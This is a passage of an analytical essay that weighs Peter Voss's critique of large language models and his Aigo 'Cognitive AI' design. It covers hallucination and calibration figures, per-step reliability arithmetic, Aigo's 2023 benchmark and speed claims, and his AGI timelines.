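Noticing that one doesn't know an answer is a practical form of metacognition. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong guesses among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini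 4 Argon.

Of every 100 questions, Argon answered about 48 correctly, guessed wrong on about two and declined about 50. Its low rate therefore didn't come from declining every question, which would have scored 0%. A model with no sense of what it knew would be very unlikely to sort the questions this well. Voss's statement that an LLM cannot tell when it doesn't know is false as a general rule, though it describes some leading models well.

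The large differences between models suggest that training matters a great deal here. If a model is trained with one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, it learns to guess when it doesn't know, because a guess can only help its score. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

A model can perform well on other measures and still guess when it cannot answer a question. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra as the most consistent model on that exam, at 92.4%, but the same model guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer.

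Monitoring one's own thoughts is a more demanding form of metacognition. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported one when Lindsey had inserted nothing. This contradicts Voss's claim that LLMs "simply don't have that", though the ability works far too rarely for anyone to rely on it to supervise a model's thinking.

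### 95% per step

Voss argues that even a fairly accurate model will fail at work with many steps, such as customer support. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the chance of getting through eight steps is

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

The sum is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Suppose that the agent catches 80% of its errors and retries those steps once, again with a 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability

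0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988

and eight steps succeed about 91% of the time. Over fifty steps, the chance of success is 55% with these corrections and 8% without them.

A programming agent can run its code and see an error message. A support agent that misunderstands what a customer wants gets no such message and has to notice the mistake by itself. Voss's worry about reliability is therefore partly a worry about metacognition, and it is strongest where no outside check exists.

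Errors are not always independent, either. If all the mistakes fell on the same 5% of customers, the other 95% would get through all eight steps without an error. Retrying would then help less, because an agent that misread a form once would probably misread it again.

Agents complete far longer tasks than Voss's calculation would allow. At 95% per step without correction, the chance of success drops below half at the fourteenth step. The research organisation METR rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and measures the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it put the best model at about 50 minutes and found that this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Even at that pace, the length would reach nearly seven hours by December 2026, and a task that long can take hundreds of steps. To finish 200 steps half the time, an agent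 needs an effective success rate of about 99.65% per step.

Long calculations are another test. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, Von Hippel (2026) describes a challenge he set for AI companies in theoretical physics, his former field. He wanted a problem that was hard because it took a lot of computation, not because it required a new idea. Claude met the challenge within a month.

However, a business usually needs more than a 50% chance of success. If failures strike at a constant rate, an agent that completes eight-hour tasks half the time is 99% reliable only on tasks of about seven minutes:

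8 hours × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 ≈ 7 minutes

That model is rough, and tasks differ in more than length. But it explains how an agent can do a day's programming and still be risky to leave unsupervised on a customer call. Voss is right about this practical problem but wrong that it can't be fixed.

### What other researchers thought

Goertzel (2023) shared Voss's doubts about LLMs. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, he concluded that improving them step by step was not a viable route to human-level AGI with realistic amounts of computing power. He called them "closed-scope" systems, which can do many things but only the kinds of task that people had already demonstrated on the internet. He also quoted Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who had called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI.

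Goertzel was more careful than Voss. He limited his conclusion to LLMs much like those of 2023, explicitly excluding later designs with radically new elements, and he thought LLMs could become a significant part of an AGI. But his "closed scope" is hard to reconcile with the mathematics of 2026. The internet contained many proofs about operators, but none that settled the problem Claude solved.

Voss writes that it is now "quite widely acknowledged" that LLMs, and statistical models trained on big data more generally, will not be enough for AGI. He had good support for this in 2025. In a survey for a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. But they answered before the results of 2026, and the question was about scaling. A researcher could doubt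 that bigger models would be enough and still expect LLMs to reach AGI with better training, memory and error-checking.

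## How Cognitive AI is meant to work and what Aigo has shown

Even if LLMs never reach AGI, Cognitive AI needs evidence of its own. Voss's design is a reasonable response to the weaknesses he sees in LLMs, and an earlier commercial version did useful work. But there is little public evidence that the design can develop into an AGI. The evidence is mostly one small test from 2023, which his company designed and marked, and his reports of progress since then.

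### Two sentences about Tina

Aigo's system stores what it knows in a knowledge graph, with items as nodes and the relations between them as links. Voss and Jovanović give an example of what it has to learn: "Tina wants a dog and a cat. Actually, Tina only wants a cat." They don't publish a trace of the system processing these sentences, but their paper and Voss's essays imply roughly the following steps.

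The system first parses the sentence using the conversation so far, its existing knowledge and its current goals. It must work out that Tina is a person and that "wants" connects her to two animals. It then looks for Tina and the animals in the graph. Aigo supplies a few thousand general concepts in advance, such as "person" and "animal", so the graph probably already contains "dog" and "cat" but not Tina.

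Next comes an assessment. According to Voss, the system checks whether it understands each input, whether the input makes sense, whether it contradicts existing knowledge and what else it brings to mind. The first sentence is new and contradicts nothing, so the system adds two links:

- Tina → wants → dog
- Tina → wants → cat

The second sentence conflicts with the first because of the word "only". "Tina wants a cat" would have been consistent with both links. The system has to cancel the link to the dog and keep the one to the cat. It also has to restrict "only" to pets, since Tina presumably still wants other kinds of things.

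It is less clear what happens to the cancelled link. If the system deletes it, nobody can later look up what Tina wanted at first. Earley Information Science's summary of Voss's views describes a graph that can hold contradictions, so the system may keep the old link and mark it as out of date.

To answer "What does Tina want?", the system follows the remaining link to "cat". Another link, from "cat" to "animal", lets it answer whether she wants an animal. Metacognition is supposed to supervise this process. If the user knows two Tinas, for example, the system should detect the ambiguity and ask which one the user means.

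This kind of update takes effect at once and doesn't change the rest of the graph, so a fact about Tina can't damage the system's knowledge of French. Voss told the Data Engineering Podcast that each item can also be tagged with where it came from, when, and how reliable the source is. That would make the system much easier to audit than an LLM. Ordinary databases have the same advantages, though, and the hard part is turning language and experience into the right links.

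### Concepts, memory and senses

In the 2023 paper, each concept is a vector whose numbers stand for labelled features. The features of a particular dog, Rover, feed into the concept "dog", which feeds into "animal". These vectors can differ in length, unlike those in an LLM.

But it isn't obvious how to compare vectors of different lengths. Suppose Rover's vector lists a weight of 30 kg, a height of 60 cm and an ear length, while a large crate's vector lists the same weight and height but a number of handles instead of an ear length. If the system compares only the features they share, Rover and the crate are identical. If it counts missing features as zero, they differ, but so do two pictures of Rover if his ears are hidden in one. Voss and Jovanović give no rule for this. They also leave out the algorithm that forms "dog" from individual dogs, how the parser works and the mechanism behind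 metacognition.

The same graph serves as long-term and short-term memory. Nodes the system has recently used stay active, so if the next sentence begins with "She", the active node for Tina helps the system identify who "she" is. Voss and Jovanović think learning, memory and reasoning interact too closely to be split into separate modules. In the later INSA design, fuzzy pattern matching and symbolic reasoning also share the graph. Voss told Boom Room that this combines the robustness of neural networks with the reliability of logic.

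In *The Secret is Out*, Voss lists the system's main learning mechanisms, including pattern matching, prediction, association, generalisation, imitation and "some reinforcement learning", and adds "No backprop." His inclusion of reinforcement learning seems to conflict with his statement in the Boom Room interview that LLMs can never learn incrementally as long as they rely on backpropagation or reinforcement learning. He may have a different kind of reinforcement learning in mind, but he doesn't describe it.

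Under the "Helen-Hawking" idea of an AGI with limited senses, the system would see a computer desktop and act through a mouse and keyboard. Its developers could start with simple images and later show it video or a live camera feed. The paper concedes that the lack of depth perception may be a limitation, since even blind people learn about space from touch and sound. In 2024, Voss told InTechnology that the commercial system handled only text, while the AGI development system had vision and was training in a virtual world.

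The system gets its basic knowledge from a curriculum. About half of Aigo's team write its lessons and tests. Voss calls them "AI psychologists", and they have backgrounds in fields such as linguistics and education. For common-sense knowledge, the system would also query LLMs and cross-check their answers. Voss suggests storing the results in a separate knowledge graph, a little like Wikipedia.

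Such checks should catch many random errors, but they will catch fewer of the errors LLMs share, because the models train on much of the same text. The plan also makes Cognitive AI partly dependent on Statistical AI, although Voss expects LLMs to become redundant eventually.

### The test of August 2023

Voss and Jovanović report a test in which their team gave 419 simple statements to Aigo, GPT-4 (with an 8,000-token context window) and Anthropic's Claude 2 (with a 100,000-token window), then asked 737 questions. An answer counted as correct if it was relevant, grammatical and right according to the correct source of information. Aigo scored 88.89%, Claude 2 35.33% and GPT-4 less than 1%.

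The paper says that GPT-4 was "unable to perform the test". It probably ran out of room in its context window. The sentences about Tina are eight or nine tokens each. At ten tokens per statement, all 419 would take about 4,200 tokens, which would fit. Adding ten tokens for each question and ten for each answer brings the total to about 19,000, more than twice the window. If the team entered the statements one at a time and GPT-4 replied to each with 30 tokens, the window was full about halfway through the statements, before the team had asked any questions.

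Claude 2's low score is harder to attribute to a limited context window. The 1,156 statements and questions would have overflowed its window only if each one, with its reply, averaged more than about 86 tokens. Long replies could have pushed the average that high, but Aigo's large lead is still some evidence that its graph kept track of changing facts better than a 2023 LLM did.

It is unclear how the answers were scored, because neither percentage matches a whole number of correct answers out of 737. For Aigo, 655 correct answers would be 88.87% and 656 would be 89.01%. For Claude 2, 260 would be 35.28% and 261 would be 35.41%. Allowing half marks doesn't produce the published figures either. Both figures would fit 450 questions, with 400 correct for Aigo and 159 for Claude 2, but that is a guess. The paper refers readers elsewhere for the details.

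A bigger problem is that Aigo tested its own product on a task that suits it, since knowledge graphs are designed for storing and correcting short facts. Voss and Jovanović themselves write that an outside party should ideally develop such benchmarks, to avoid tests built around what a system can already do.

The tested system also seems to have lacked much of the design that the paper recommends. According to the paper, Aigo's then-current version had no integrated support for vectors and relied on rule systems that the team planned to remove. The paper also lists real-time concept formation among the features still to add. The test is therefore evidence for a knowledge graph with a good parser, but it provides little evidence about whether the system can form concepts.

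Aigo does not appear to have published a rerun of the test on newer models. Voss now says LLM context windows may hold hundreds of thousands of words, and 419 short statements would fill a tiny part of one. A current LLM would probably do far better than Claude 2 did.

### A thousand times faster at what?

Voss often says that his graph is a thousand times faster than commercial graph databases. In the paper's comparison with Neo4j, a widely used one, a million node searches took 446 milliseconds in Aigo and about twelve and a half minutes in Neo4j.

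Speed matters for this design because the system consults its graph constantly. If understanding a sentence took 10,000 searches, Aigo would need less than five milliseconds for them and Neo4j more than seven seconds. The comparison measures only how quickly a program finds something it has already stored, not how intelligent it is. A hash table, a standard tool in most programming languages, can be just as fast. Much of the gap probably comes from the overhead of calling an external database, which Aigo avoids by keeping the graph in its own memory.

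### Flowers and hand-written rules

Voss says the commercial version has earned more than $100 million in enterprise revenue. His best-known customer is the gift company 1-800-Flowers, which normally hired 3,000 temporary workers for two weeks around Valentine's Day. Voss told Boom Room that Aigo took over the company's chat support and automated 90% of it. The system kept a separate profile for each customer, so if someone had bought birthday chocolates for a niece, it could suggest them again a year later.

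To achieve this, people entered business rules and other knowledge by hand, work that Voss says cost several hundred thousand dollars. The system could not learn the job by reading the manuals, so it would have failed his own call-centre test. Voss acknowledges that the company stepped into the Narrow AI trap "with eyes wide open" to make the product competent quickly.

Aigo's commercial record shows that businesses will pay for a dependable chatbot with a good memory. It is poor evidence that a machine can learn in the way Voss wants, because much of the chatbot's intelligence came from the people who wrote its rules, as it did with Deep Blue.

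### Eighteen months away

In late 2024 Aigo turned back to AGI, removed the hand-written rules from its commercial engine and restored vision. Voss describes the new project in *The Secret is Out*. The essay is undated, but he says the project launched "just over a year ago", so he probably wrote it around the start of 2026.

By then the team had 12 people. Voss says they had trained the system to roughly the language and reasoning level of a three- to four-year-old and were moving on to age five. He says this took less than ten person-years of work and no cloud computing. The goal is an AGI that runs on one off-the-shelf computer and can learn any cognitive task that an educated remote worker can. Voss wants to add about 50 people to the team to reach that goal within 18 to 24 months. In the Boom Room interview, later in 2026, he estimated that reaching the level of a college graduate would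 take about 18 months, again subject to funding.

The comparison with a child is difficult to judge because the essay includes no test scores, although Voss says the company checks each stage with its own benchmarks and standard cognitive tests. He also lists theory of mind among the abilities that still need work. One part of it, understanding that other people can hold false beliefs, usually begins to develop in children at around four.

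Aigo also frequently retrains the system from scratch. This takes between a few minutes and a couple of hours, and the team then runs more than 20,000 lines of tests to check that nothing has got worse. This is a sensible way to develop software and far cheaper than retraining an LLM, but it gives no evidence that the system can accumulate knowledge for years, an ability Voss says LLMs lack.

Aigo has made some progress on its 2023 roadmap. Voss reports that the team has restored the senses and reduced the hand-coded rules, which were the plan's first steps, but the "High School" and "Graduate" levels and full AGI are still ahead. The company has also shrunk since Voss said on the Data Engineering Podcast that it had about three dozen people and needed at least 50, although the three dozen probably included commercial staff. If 62 people worked for 18 to 24 months, they would put in 93 to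 124 person-years, roughly ten times the work that Voss says it took to reach the level of a small child.

His earlier forecasts are a reason for doubt. Voss (2006) was convinced that AGI would arrive in less than ten years, and said his company projected three to six. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* records that in 2007 he again predicted less than ten years, and probably less than five. He also held in 2006 that no fundamental technology remained to be invented, and twenty years later he sees no "fundamental theoretical or technical issues".

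Voss blames the delay on a lack of money and says he measures the distance to AGI in dollars rather than years. Nobody can check this kind of forecast until an investor has paid for the work, though he may be right that more money would have helped.

### Replies to Voss

Few people have responded to the proposal in detail, partly because there is little to examine. One reader who wanted to know what Voss meant by a "world model" complained that Aigo's website had no information about it. But a participant in an AGI mailing list found Aigo refreshing because it had working demonstrations, when most of the designs under discussion were only ideas. A reader of one of Voss's essays asked how refusal fits into such a system, since a machine that reasons and remembers well can still take an irreversible action.

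The most detailed reply is *INSA versus English*, a blog post by someone working on another approach called Semantic AI. Some of its criticism doesn't apply to INSA. For example, it asks whether people should learn INSA instead of English, although INSA is a design for a machine and its users would speak to it in ordinary language. But the post also asks what INSA does with figurative phrases such as "a bridge too far", and points out that a single English word can have dozens of meanings.

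This is a serious problem for a system that turns sentences into links. "Tina works like a dog" should not lead it to assign Tina any features of a dog. If the system picks the wrong meaning, it stores a false fact, which may distort how it interprets later sentences. Voss would presumably answer that context resolves most ambiguities and that metacognition prompts the system to ask about the rest. The published test used simple facts, so it doesn't show how well this works. LLMs handle common idioms easily because those idioms appear so often in their training data.

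### Why cognitive architectures fell behind

Researchers have been building cognitive architectures for more than forty years. Soar, one of the best known, dates from the early 1980s. Voss acknowledges that the field never had a breakthrough like that of neural networks, which quickly became valuable once people scaled them up.

He offers two explanations, one technical and one financial. The technical one is that earlier architectures were too modular and lacked both a fast common store for all kinds of knowledge and a smooth way to move between patterns and symbols. He says INSA has solved these problems. The financial one is that investors follow momentum. Voss says there are very few other projects in the field, although he mentions a fairly large one at Intel.

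The funding explanation is only partly convincing. Neural networks were also out of fashion until 2012, when a three-person team from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network trained on two gaming graphics cards. Investment followed this cheap result, which outsiders could check.

Aigo could try something similar, since its system trains on a single computer. It could let independent researchers spend an afternoon teaching the system something its developers had not prepared for, and then test what it had learned. If the system learns like a small child, this test would be much more convincing than another roadmap.

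### Other ways to go beyond LLMs

Someone who accepts all of Voss's criticisms of LLMs could still prefer an alternative other than Cognitive AI. Most of the main ones keep far more of neural networks than he does.

Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, also reject the idea that scaling is enough, pointing to persistent problems with symbolic reasoning in large models. They propose integrating neural networks with symbolic reasoning. They describe the neuro-symbolic field as a "broad church" with many possible designs, so an argument for the field does not by itself support INSA.

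Goertzel's project, OpenCog Hyperon, is closer to Voss's in that it puts a shared graph of knowledge at the centre. But Goertzel wants several kinds of AI to work on that graph together, including logical inference, evolutionary search and neural networks. LLMs can be one of the components.

François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, favours program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits a few examples. Given the pairs 2 → 4 and 5 → 10, it might find "double the number". The search is difficult because the number of possible programs grows explosively with their length. ARC Prize, the organisation he co-founded, thinks the most promising new ideas combine program synthesis with deep learning, which is good at perception and at the intuition needed to guide a search. A neural network can suggest which programs to try first, and running them on the examples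 shows which ones work.

Voss, by contrast, told the Data Engineering Podcast that there "isn't much to be salvaged" from the transformer approach behind today's LLMs. His system keeps the pattern matching of neural networks but not the training method that has made them successful. LLMs have meanwhile become more neuro-symbolic. When Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, for example, a neural network found the argument and a symbolic proof checker verified it.
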